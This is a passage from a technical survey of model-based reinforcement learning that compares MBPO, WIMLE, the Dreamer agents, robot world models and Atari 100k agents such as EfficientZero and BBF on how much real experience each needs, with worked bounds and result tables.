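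A test on steering a vehicle along a set path, in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Trajectory Control* (2023), gave the same result. MBPO and REDQ both came close to their final performance after about 50,000 steps, while SAC needed about 500,000. An agent that searched with a learned ensemble instead of training a policy finished learning within 5,000 steps, but its final performance was the lowest of the four.

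Most of MBPO's advantage over SAC on these tasks therefore seems to come from making many more updates per real step. Imagined data is one way to keep so many updates from going wrong, and a better value estimate is another. The same argument about replay applied in the maze, but here replay needed the better value estimate before it was competitive with imagined data.

### How errors compound

Short rollouts limit the damage from compounding error. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses this error with a bound for agents that train on long rollouts without returning to real states. The bound separates errors in the predicted reward from errors in the predicted next state.

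The bound uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. Write L_f for the constant of the dynamics, L_r for that of the reward and L_π for that of the policy. If the imagined state is off by a small distance d, the policy's action is off by up to L_π d, so the next state is off by up to L_f(1 + L_π)d, plus whatever new error the model makes. Let ε_rew and ε_dyn be the model's largest errors in a single step. For deterministic dynamics, the true and imagined returns of a policy then differ by at most

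ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f(1 + L_π)) ]

If γ = 0.9 and L_f(1 + L_π) and L_r(1 + L_π) both equal 1, the coefficient of the reward error is 1/0.1 = 10 and the coefficient of the dynamics error is 0.9/(0.1 × 0.1) = 90. The reward model makes a separate error at each step, so its coefficient is the discounted sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Dynamics errors accumulate in the imagined state, which is off by up to t times ε_dyn after t steps, so their coefficient is the discounted sum of 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is 90. If both errors are 0.01, the reward model contributes at most 0.1 to the gap and the dynamics model at most 0.9. For comparison, the highest possible return is 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

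The bound holds only if γ L_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, L_f(1 + L_π) must stay below about 1.11. At 1.1, the coefficient of the dynamics error has already risen from 90 to 900. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when this condition fails.

Walking robots probably fall in that range. MBPO's discount factor is 0.99, which puts the limit at about 1.01. If some part of the state stays the same when nothing acts on it, L_f is at least 1. Staying under the limit then requires a policy that hardly reacts to the state, but a controller that keeps a body upright has to react. Short rollouts still help when the bound guarantees nothing, because the error has less time to grow. With a factor of 1.5, an error of ε per step can become 2.5ε after two steps and 113ε after ten.

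Where the bound applies, it is usually far too pessimistic. Timor and colleagues found that it held in all 525 configurations they tested, 150 of them synthetic and 375 from a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 29 on the control problem, 286 on the synthetic tests and 65 overall. In the worst configurations, however, the gap was more than 99.8% of the bound, so a formula that uses the same constants could be only slightly tighter.

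They also trained networks on growing amounts of data from a synthetic environment. Ten times as much data cut the reward error about ninefold but the dynamics error by only about a fifth. Yet the predicted rewards were a large part of the problem when MBPO failed badly, even though one would expect from this result and the two coefficients that a failing agent would predict dynamics badly and rewards fairly well.

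### Fifteen tasks from another benchmark

MBPO became known for its results on tasks from OpenAI Gym. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar bodies, including a hopper, a walker and a humanoid, and uses the same physics engine. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) ran MBPO with the same settings on six Gym tasks and fifteen Control Suite tasks. They used single-step rollouts, which matched the original MBPO results on Gym.

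MBPO matched or beat SAC on every Gym task tested. On the Control Suite, its results ranged from keeping pace with SAC to learning nothing. In six of the fifteen tasks (seven according to a later paper by the same researchers), MBPO never improved on its random starting policy, while SAC began to improve straight away. ALM, another agent that trains on imagined data but is built on a different model-free method, showed the same pattern.

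They blame the synthetic data for the collapse because it is the only difference between MBPO and SAC. They also varied the share of imagined transitions in each training batch, which is normally 95%. On the two tasks they examined, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, returns fell as the share rose, and on humanoid-stand even a small share did severe harm. They then tried 174 variations of the settings in 441 runs, and none worked consistently.

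In the Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed, the model predicted poorly even on the data it had trained on. Its error settled above 25% of the size of the true values, and above 100% for the hoppers, compared with well below 25% on Gym. Because the rollouts were only one step long, these were errors in single predictions, not errors that had compounded over several steps.

But model error explains only part of MBPO's failures. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave MBPO a perfect model by replacing the ensemble with the simulator. MBPO could then learn in tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks, a known remedy for networks that have lost the ability to learn, let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on two tasks with four-legged walkers, though SAC with the same resets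 did better still.

The differences between the two collections offer clues but don't fully explain the results. A Gym episode typically ends when the body falls over, and a Control Suite episode doesn't. Earlier researchers had found that removing this rule from Gym's hopper was enough to make MBPO fail. But MBPO learned to walk in the Control Suite's walker task, which also lacks this rule. The authors also point out that the results don't rule out imagined data in general, since DreamerV3, which also trains its policy in imagination, does well on the Control Suite.

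### Two faults in the model's targets

In October 2025 the same two researchers published a diagnosis, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). To study the model apart from the failing policy, they trained SAC on humanoid-stand, saved its real transitions, and gradually fed them to MBPO's ensemble. Because the data came from a competent agent, any fault had to lie in how the model learned.

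One fault was that MBPO doesn't adjust its prediction targets to a common scale. Its networks predict the change in the state and the reward together, as one list of numbers. In the Control Suite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the training objective gave them too little weight relative to the state. The ensemble therefore predicted rewards near zero even for transitions that had earned much more. Because 95% of the training data was imagined, the value estimates collapsed too, and the policy had no useful signal to learn from. Rescaling rewards and states separately made the predicted rewards accurate.

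The other fault was predicting the change in the state instead of the next state. This is common practice because most of a body's state barely changes from one moment to the next, so the network mainly has to learn what does change. On humanoid-stand, however, it caused the networks to predict a much higher variance than on Gym's Walker2d, which made the imagined states noisy. Predicting the next state directly lowered the variance.

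With either repair alone, returns stayed low across the seven tasks where MBPO had failed. With both, the agent beat SAC on five of them: standing, walking and running with the humanoid, and walking and running with a four-legged body. It also kept MBPO's results on the six Gym tasks. So training on short imagined rollouts was sound in these five cases, and MBPO had failed on them because of two faults in its implementation that six years of good results on Gym had not revealed.

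The repaired method still didn't beat SAC on hopper-hop and hopper-stand. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect the hopper's contact sensors, whose readings jump when the foot touches the ground. A network that predicts a mean and a variance represents the likely values as one cluster, so it fits poorly when a reading is either near zero or large. When they removed the sensors from the observations, the agent matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop, so hopper-hop must have another problem. The diagnosis also doesn't explain why a perfect model, which has neither fault, didn't give MBPO a consistent lead.

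M2AC and MACURA extend MBPO by discarding or penalizing imagined transitions when the model is uncertain about them. This did not protect them from a badly trained model. Both failed on humanoid-stand and recovered once they had the two repairs.

### Weighting imagined steps by confidence

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) changes both the model and the way the agent uses its predictions. Like MBPO, it uses an ensemble of seven networks to generate rollouts from real states, and trains a version of SAC on them. It predicts the next state directly, as the repaired MBPO does.

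Each network takes a vector of random numbers as an extra input, so it can make different predictions for the same state and action. For each real transition, the network makes several predictions, four in the standard settings, and training corrects only the one closest to what happened. The others can still represent other outcomes. If a foot sometimes grips and sometimes slips, a network that minimizes its average error will predict something in between, which never happens. This network can instead learn to predict a grip for some random inputs and a slip for others.

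To judge an imagined step, WIMLE compares the predictions of all seven networks for several random inputs and computes their standard deviation σ, averaged over the reward and the components of the state. The transition then counts in the value update with weight

w = 1 / (σ + 1)

Real transitions have weight 1. An imagined transition has weight 1 if all predictions are the same, 1/2 if σ is 1 and 1/4 if σ is 3. Later steps of a rollout tend to get lower weights because uncertainty builds up, so the agent can use longer rollouts without a hard cut-off.

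The theoretical support for this is partial. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights don't change the values that the updates aim for, and that weights proportional to 1/σ² give the most precise result for a linear value estimate with independent noise. Their formula ranks transitions in the same order but penalizes uncertainty much less. Raising σ from 1 to 3 halves the weight, whereas the theorem would reduce it to a ninth. They also treat the model's errors as noise around the right answer, but a wrong prediction gets full weight if all seven networks agree on it. The same would happen with a reward model that predicts zero everywhere, which may be why uncertainty filters didn't prevent the failures of methods built on MBPO.

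The experiments cover 40 tasks: 16 from the Control Suite, 14 from HumanoidBench, which uses a simulated humanoid robot, and 10 from MyoSuite, where simulated muscles move the limbs. Each run lasted a million real steps. The lead was largest on the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks. The two strongest rivals there, BRO and SimbaV2, are model-free methods that use large, carefully regularized networks (scores run from 0 to 1):

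| Method | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMLE | 0.140 | 0.803 | 0.897 |
| BRO | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.864 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.082 | 0.601 | 0.808 |
| SAC | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.069 |

WIMLE scored about as high after 500,000 steps as SimbaV2 did after a million. By the end of training, its lead over BRO was small. BRO's score at 500,000 steps is oddly low given its final score, so SimbaV2 is the safer comparison at that point. On humanoid-run, Aghabozorgi and colleagues report that WIMLE was more than 50% more sample-efficient than the best rival, which means it needed at most two thirds as many steps if efficiency is the inverse of the number of steps needed. On HumanoidBench, WIMLE solved 8 of the 14 tasks, while SimbaV2 solved 5 and BRO solved 4. On MyoSuite, it matched rivals that already scored close to the maximum.

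Tests that change one part of WIMLE at a time isolate the model's effect better than comparisons with other methods, which differ in many ways. These tests used the humanoid-run task, with five runs per variant. With all weights fixed at 1, WIMLE learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than the same agent without any model. Keeping the weights but switching to an MBPO-style model, which predicts a distribution with a single peak, also made it do much worse. Longer rollouts helped up to six steps, and eight did no substantial harm. On this task, then, imagined data gave an advantage over a strong model-free agent only with both a better model and some caution about its predictions.

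The rollout length varied by task. Aghabozorgi and colleagues chose it by experiment, between one and eight steps, and the real steps used in that search aren't counted in the million. Someone training a single physical robot would have to run those extra steps on the robot. All 40 tasks also give the agent direct measurements of the body, such as joint positions and speeds, so WIMLE is still untested on camera images.

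## Dreamer in Minecraft: from a hundred million steps to recorded play alone

MBPO and WIMLE predict joint angles and speeds. Learning from camera images is harder, because even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the agent's next action. Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2019, compresses each image into a latent state and simulates future states entirely in that compressed form. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used the third version, DreamerV3, to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

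### Practising in a latent state

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. One is a memory that summarizes what the agent has seen and done so far. The other is a code for the current image, made of categories, a bit like the answers on a multiple-choice form. On each step the world model does four things:

1. It updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action.
2. It predicts the current code from the memory alone, without using the image.
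3. It computes the actual code from the memory and the image, using a network called the encoder.
4. From the memory and the actual code, it predicts the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

The model trains on sequences from a replay buffer, and its loss has three terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred measures the errors in step 4. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the gap between the predicted code and the encoder's code. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. L_rep gets a small weight because an encoder that ignored the image would produce perfectly predictable but useless codes. For the same reason, both terms switch off once the gap is small enough.

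Step 2 makes imagination possible because the model can continue without an image by using the predicted code in place of the actual one. DreamerV3 starts each rollout from a latent state in replayed experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for 15 steps without producing any images. As in MBPO, the rollouts are short and branch from real experience.

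In Minecraft, 15 steps last three quarters of a second, so most rollouts end long before the reward they are working toward. The critic has to make up the difference. Its training targets combine the imagined rewards r with its own estimates v of the states that follow:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate replaces R. Each target would use one imagined reward before the critic's estimate if λ were 0, and all the imagined rewards if λ were 1. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95. The actor learns to prefer actions whose R is higher than the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for randomness. In the real environment, the agent follows the actor without searching.

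Much of the remaining design is meant to make the same settings work across different tasks. For example, rewards can differ in size by a factor of thousands between games, so DreamerV3 predicts them on a scale based on sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft.

### A diamond in every run, but in few episodes

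Each Minecraft episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, the agent first has to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, then a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore. It smelts the ore in a furnace and uses the iron to make an iron pickaxe, the only one of the three that can mine diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items in an episode, the last of which is the diamond. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 36,000 steps, which is half an hour at 20 steps per second.

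The rewards along the way are essential because DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. The researchers also simplified the controls. Crafting an item takes a single abstract action instead of mouse movements in a menu, and they changed how blocks break because a policy that acts partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

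Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 ten times for 100 million steps each, or about 58 days of continuous play per run. (The paper gives about 100 days, which doesn't match its rate of 20 steps per second.) DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in every run. Three model-free agents, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, never found one, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 earned an average of 9.1 points per episode, IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. The researchers had tuned the other agents' settings but left DreamerV3's at their defaults.

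Finding one diamond in 58 days is a low standard, however. At the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. If every episode lasted the full half hour, that would be 125 hours of play per success. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps.

The 20 minutes measures how well someone plays after learning the game, so it is better compared with the trained agent's 125 hours, which is up to 375 times as long. Dividing 100 million by 24,000 does not show that the agent needs 4,000 times as much experience as a person, because the 100 million steps include all of the agent's learning.

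The experiment also doesn't give a ratio of steps between DreamerV3 and its rivals, because the rivals never reached the target. A rough ratio is available from DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, where DreamerV3 scored higher after 100 million steps than the model-free agents IMPALA and R2D2+ did after a billion. Hafner and colleagues point out that those two agents were not designed for data efficiency.

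DreamerV3 uses more computation to make up for some of the missing experience. In Minecraft, it trains on 32 replayed steps for every new one. If it starts a rollout from each replayed step, it generates about 480 imagined steps per real step. A run still needed only one GPU for nine days.

### Which signals taught the agent

On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues also stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on image reconstruction. This makes sense when rewards are rare, because every frame still gives the model thousands of pixels to learn from.

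The test shows how much prediction helps in learning good features, a benefit that agents like MR.Q get without imagined rollouts. It doesn't show how much training on imagined rollouts contributes, because both versions still trained the actor and critic on them.

Reconstructing images doesn't require rewards, so a world model could do much of its learning from video that someone else has recorded.

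### Dreamer 4: no steps of its own

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which learns from recorded Minecraft play and never plays the game itself during training. OpenAI collected the recordings, 2,541 hours in all, from paid contractors for an earlier agent, VPT. They include the players' mouse movements and key presses, recorded 20 times a second.

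That comes to about 183 million recorded steps, more than the 100 million DreamerV3 took itself. Dreamer 4 learns without taking any real steps, but the people whose play was recorded already knew how to play, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover by accident that trees give wood. With recorded data, nobody has to run a half-trained agent in the environment, which matters more for a robot than for a computer game.

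The world model is a 2-billion-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It generates the latent state of each frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. A standard model of this kind needed 64 stages per frame and produced 0.8 frames per second on one GPU. Dreamer 4 needs four stages and produces 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the game itself. At each stage, the network predicts the clean latent state instead of the direction in which to change the noisy one, to keep small flaws from building up over a long rollout.

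Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the recorded video from the recorded actions.
2. The researchers add outputs that predict the reward and the human player's next action, given one of 20 subtasks such as "mine iron ore". Predicting the player's action gives a first policy by imitation, known as behavior cloning.
3. With the world model frozen, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations.

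In the third phase, the update depends only on whether an action turned out better or worse than the critic predicted, not by how much. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the cloned one. This is sensible because a policy that learns to exploit an error in the model isn't tested in the real game until training is over.

### What imagination added to imitation

The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It got a diamond in seven of them (0.7%). In those seven, it took 20.7 minutes on average to get the diamond, about as long as an experienced human takes. That average excludes the 993 episodes in which it failed.

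A series of simpler agents shows where the performance came from:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained only on recordings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from scratch, no subtasks | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from scratch, with subtasks | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
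| Dreamer 4 (the same, plus imagined practice) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Gemma 3 is a general model that Google pretrained on images and text, with far more data and computation than the world model. The world model was still the better starting point for imitation, so learning to predict Minecraft video had taught it features useful for playing the game. Imagined practice then barely changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe, but it raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by a factor of 1.7 and produced the only diamonds. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe, in successful episodes, from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

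The subtasks helped at least as much. During the test, the agent worked through a list that the researchers had written: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table and so on, up to the diamond. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out each item, but the order was built in. Cloning from the world model produced an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with subtasks and only 0.1% without them.

This affects the comparison with VPT, which had no list of subtasks. The fairer comparison is with the second row of the table, where the gap is much smaller. OpenAI trained VPT to imitate 270,000 hours of web video, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used, and worked out which keys the players had pressed using the contractors' recordings. VPT never made a wooden pickaxe. Another version went on to play the game itself for 194,000 hours and obtained diamonds, using 720 GPUs for nine days.

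The results of the two Dreamers aren't directly comparable either. Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode, but it had to craft with the mouse and saw only the screen, while DreamerV3 also received an exact count of the items it was carrying. Dreamer 4 also took a lot of computing power to train. The researchers used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips for their models.

They also let a person play inside the world model. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. However, the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so it can't reliably keep a mine where it was ten minutes earlier, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists consistency over long periods first among the open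 problems for video world models.

Recordings with actions are much rarer than plain video, so the researchers tested how many the model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. This gave 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another. With ten hours of actions, the figures were 53% and 75%. The researchers tested how well the model predicted video, but didn't train a playing agent from so few labelled hours. Still, the results suggest that most of a world model's knowledge could come from ordinary web video.

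### Recorded data for robot arms

For robots, recorded data rarely match the new task as closely as the contractors' play matched the diamond challenge. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) used 60,000 recordings from six kinds of simulated body, without rewards and with behavior ranging from skilled to useless. They pretrained world models similar to DreamerV3's on this data, then had an agent learn each of 72 tasks from camera images, 50 with a robot arm and 22 with moving bodies such as walkers.

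Simply continuing to train the pretrained model on the new task often didn't help. When the arm had to place an object on a shelf, for example, the agent's first attempts looked nothing like the recordings, so the model's predictions were poor. As the model trained on those attempts, it forgot what it had learned before. Imagined rollouts also never got near the shelf, because they started only from states the agent had reached itself.

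Zhao and colleagues made two changes. They picked out the recordings whose first image resembled the new task and continued to mix them into training. This kept the model from forgetting and gave imagined rollouts better starting points. They also cloned a policy from the same recordings and let it control the robot for part of some episodes, which brought the agent into situations the model could predict well.

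With both changes, the agent's overall score after 150,000 real steps was nearly twice that of DreamerV3 or the model-free agent DrQ-v2, both trained from scratch. Those two agents needed 500,000 steps on the moving bodies and a million on the arm tasks to match it, about 3.3 and 6.7 times as many. Pretraining took about 48 GPU-hours, and each run on a new task took about 8.

Those ratios leave out the recordings, which contain 10 million pairs of observation and action. That is about 139,000 for each of the 72 tasks, similar to what the agent collected itself. The arm recordings also came from agents that had already learned these same tasks, with noise added to make them worse. Training those agents took real steps too, although the recordings can be reused for other tasks without being collected again.

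*AcceRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving in fine-tuning a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On LIBERO-Spatial, a group of simulated arm tasks, adding a world model cut the real steps needed for a similar return by a factor of about 200. That factor leaves out the demonstrations the policy had already learned from and the recorded attempts used to train the world model (1,000 according to the abstract, 2,000 according to the results section). The LIBERO experiments took about 384 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

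Part of the saving may also come from a better reward. In the real task, the agent learns little until it succeeds. In imagination, a second network estimates the chance of success from each predicted image, and the reward for a step is the change in that estimate:

r = M(o′) − M(o)

This is the reward-shaping formula from the opening section with γ set to 1. The rewards in a rollout add up to the change in the estimated chance of success, so the agent gets a signal of whether it is getting closer to success even from a two-step rollout, the length used on LIBERO. The version without a world model had no such signal. Giving both versions this reward would show how much the imagined steps contribute by themselves.

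Both of these studies took place entirely in simulation. Doing the same for physical robots is difficult partly because a sufficiently detailed video model takes a lot of computation to run, and even more when the algorithm has to trace every reward back through the model to correct the policy. *Ep#101* (Paxton, 2026) presents a method by Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt in which a large world model generates the rollouts and a small one calculates how a change in the actions would have changed the result. The resulting policies worked on real robots without further training, and the method needed fewer samples than PPO to learn to push a T-shaped block.

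*RISE* (2026) divides its world model differently, using one network to predict what several cameras will show and another to judge how far the task has progressed. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a single video model to predict both the images and the reward, and improves the policy inside that model. Its stated aim is to eliminate the cost of physical interaction, but two of its four phases collect new data. In the first phase, people operate the robot by remote control and the policy makes its own attempts. In the last, the improved policy runs outside the model, and its successes and failures become training data for the next round.

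## Atari after two hours of play: agents with and without a world model

In the Atari 100k benchmark, many agents with and without a world model have played the same games for the same length of time. This allows a closer comparison than DreamerV3's Minecraft results, which gave no ratio of steps against model-free agents. Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2020 with 26 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent may take 100,000 actions in each game. Each action repeats for four frames at 60 frames per second, so the limit is about 111 minutes of play. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), the professional game tester whose scores serve as the human reference had about as long to practise.

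### One number for 26 games

A win in Pong is worth at most 21 points, while a good game of Asterix is worth thousands. Researchers therefore convert each result into a human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

Scores are normalized so that random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points and the human 30.5. EfficientZero, an agent with a world model, scored 414, so its normalized score is (414 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.3, or 1,430%. In Alien, random play scores 228, the human 7,128 and EfficientZero 809, or 8% when normalized. The average of the two games is over 700%, although the agent had barely begun to learn Alien.

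A single game can also inflate the mean across the whole benchmark. In the results compiled in *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), EfficientZero has a mean of 194.5%, but without Breakout it would be about 145%. The median, 109%, is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th highest scores, so Breakout can't inflate it. But an agent could also lose everything it had learned in its 12 worst games without changing the median. Many recent papers prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of all runs.

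### A video model and a retuned Rainbow

Kaiser and colleagues also built the first agent for the benchmark, SimPLe. Its world model predicts the next image of the game from recent images and the agent's action. A model-free algorithm trained a policy on this predicted video, and the policy then played the real game to collect more data. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports a mean of 33% and a median of 13% for SimPLe. Ordinary model-free agents with their usual settings scored much lower after two hours of play.

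Those settings were the weak point of the comparison. To test their case for replay, van Hasselt and colleagues retuned Rainbow, a version of DQN with six improvements that its designers had tuned for 500 times as much play. They kept the algorithm but had it train after every action instead of every fourth, and pass rewards back over 20 steps at once instead of three. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind REDQ) lists the retuned agent with a mean of 35% and a median of 19%, slightly better than SimPLe on both. Most of SimPLe's apparent advantage had come from its rivals' poor settings. Both agents were still far worse than the human.

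### EfficientZero: searching without images

SimPLe's model had to predict every pixel. The model in MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent, predicts only what planning needs, as Zidan and colleagues put it. One network turns recent images into a latent state. Another predicts the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and an action. A third estimates the value of a latent state and the probability that each action is the best one there.

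Before each real action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of imagined futures by repeating three steps:

1. Starting from the current latent state, follow the tree downward. In each state s, choose the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
2. On reaching an action that the search hasn't tried yet, use the model to predict the next latent state and reward, and estimate the new state's value.
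3. Use that estimate, and the rewards along the path, to update Q for every action on the path.

Here Q is the average return found so far, P is the network's probability for the action, N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen an action in that state, N(s, a) is the number of times it chose this particular action, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.25 and the search has gone left eight times and right once. Left has Q = 0.5 and P = 0.8, and right has Q = 0.4 and P = 0.2. Left scores 0.83 and right scores 0.78, so the search goes left again. After two more tries that leave left's Q at 0.5, left's score falls to 0.80 and right's rises to 0.81, so the search tries right. This way, most of the search goes to promising actions, but the others still get tried.

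When the search ends, the agent favours the action the search chose most often. The counts of how often the search chose each action also become the training target for the policy P, so later searches start from better guesses.

EfficientZero (Ye et al., 2021) adapts MuZero to small amounts of data with three additions. One is a consistency loss, which trains each predicted latent state to match the one that the encoder computes from the actual next image. MuZero trains its latent states only through errors in reward, value and policy. Like DreamerV3's image reconstruction, the consistency loss gives the model a training signal when rewards are rare.

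Another addition is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, so it doesn't have to predict the exact frame of a reward. A player can often see that the opponent will miss the ball without knowing exactly when the point will come.

The last addition corrects for the age of stored data. A stored sequence contains the actions of an earlier, weaker policy, so its rewards underestimate what the current policy would earn. For older sequences, EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards and runs a new search to estimate the value of what follows.

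EfficientZero was the first agent to outscore the human tester on both the mean and the median. Training took 8.5 hours per game on four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores.

### BBF: the same level without planning

Two years later, Schwarzer and colleagues presented BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), which uses Q-learning without search or imagined experience. It reached an IQM of 1.045, about the same as EfficientZero. Training took ten hours per game on half of an Nvidia A100 GPU and one processor core, or 5 GPU-hours compared with EfficientZero's 34.

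BBF makes eight updates per action, 32 times as many as the original DQN. With so many updates on so little data, a network tends to fit its earliest experience too closely and then has trouble learning anything new. A larger network can make this worse. The performance of SR-SPR, BBF's predecessor, collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its standard network.

Their main remedy is to partly randomize the network's weights at regular intervals. Every 40,000 updates, BBF gives the final layers new random weights and moves the image-processing layers halfway towards random values. At eight updates per action, this happens about 20 times in two hours of play. BBF keeps the replay buffer, so the agent can relearn from all its experience, including its better later play, without being tied to what it learned early on. BBF also uses weight decay, which discourages overfitting by continually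 shrinking the weights. With these measures, a 15-layer network with layers four times the usual width improved the score.

After each reset, BBF first learns quickly and roughly, passing rewards back over ten steps and using a discount factor of 0.97, which corresponds to looking about 33 steps ahead. Over the next 10,000 updates, it shortens the ten steps to three and raises the discount factor to 0.997, or about 333 steps ahead. Passing rewards back over more steps spreads reward information faster but is less accurate in the end, so the schedule gets some of the benefit of both settings.

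BBF's predictive side task, inherited from the SPR agent, closely resembles EfficientZero's consistency loss. A small network takes the current latent state and the actions that followed, and predicts the latent states of the next few images. BBF uses these predictions only to train its encoder, never to choose actions or produce experience. Removing the side task substantially reduced BBF's performance. The task isn't enough by itself, though. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a mean of 65% for SPR and 91% for MR.Q, another model-free agent that learns by prediction.

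EfficientZero and BBF also train on similar amounts of data per action. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per action, but each uses eight times as many examples as a BBF update, so it trains on as many examples as BBF would in 9.6 updates. Since the two agents have a lot in common and similar scores, much of EfficientZero's advantage over earlier agents may not have come from its search.

Schwarzer and colleagues also found that BBF reached human level by IQM in about a fifth as many steps as SR-SPR and at most a sixteenth as many as DQN or Rainbow. With only two updates per action, BBF had a higher IQM after 50,000 steps than DreamerV3 and IRIS, two agents with world models, had after 100,000.

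### Sharper imagination at a price

IRIS, STORM and DIAMOND, like Dreamer, train a policy on imagined rollouts and don't search when they play. They differ mainly in how they predict the next image. IRIS turns each image into a series of discrete tokens, which a transformer predicts one at a time. This preserves detail but is slow. STORM also uses a transformer but represents each image with a single token, so it needs far fewer predictions. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which removes noise in stages as Dreamer 4 does, but it works directly on pixels and so keeps small details that a compressed code may lose.

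*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists 7 hours of training per game on an A100 for STORM, 98 for DIAMOND and 168 for IRIS. (Schwarzer and colleagues say IRIS needed only half the GPU for that week, which would make its figure 84.) The JEDI agent runs diffusion in a latent state with a twelfth as many numbers as the image, and trains in 38 hours. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) saves time by denoising several future frames at once. On a subset of the games, its agent played equally well with half the denoising steps.

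Even with these improvements, the group still scores below the best agents that search. *Simulus* (2025), a world model that works on discrete symbols, scores highest in the group, with a mean of 164.5% and a median of 98.2%.

### One world model for all the games

Almost every agent on the benchmark starts from scratch on each game, so its overall result comes from 26 separately trained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent, Mixture-of-World Models, on all 26 games together. Each game activates three of 12 expert transformers, plus one transformer that all the games share. Games that shift the weights in similar directions early in training share an image encoder. The agent still takes 100,000 actions per game, so it learns from 2.6 million actions in all.

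The joint agent's mean is 110.4%, against 114.3% for the 26 separate STORM models that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison, and it takes up half as much storage. Its median is only 37.7%. When Zhang and colleagues gave plain STORM all the games and a label for each, it failed to learn effectively, so the specialised parts were necessary. But the joint agent didn't outperform the separate ones, so there is no sign in these results that experience of one game saves steps in another.

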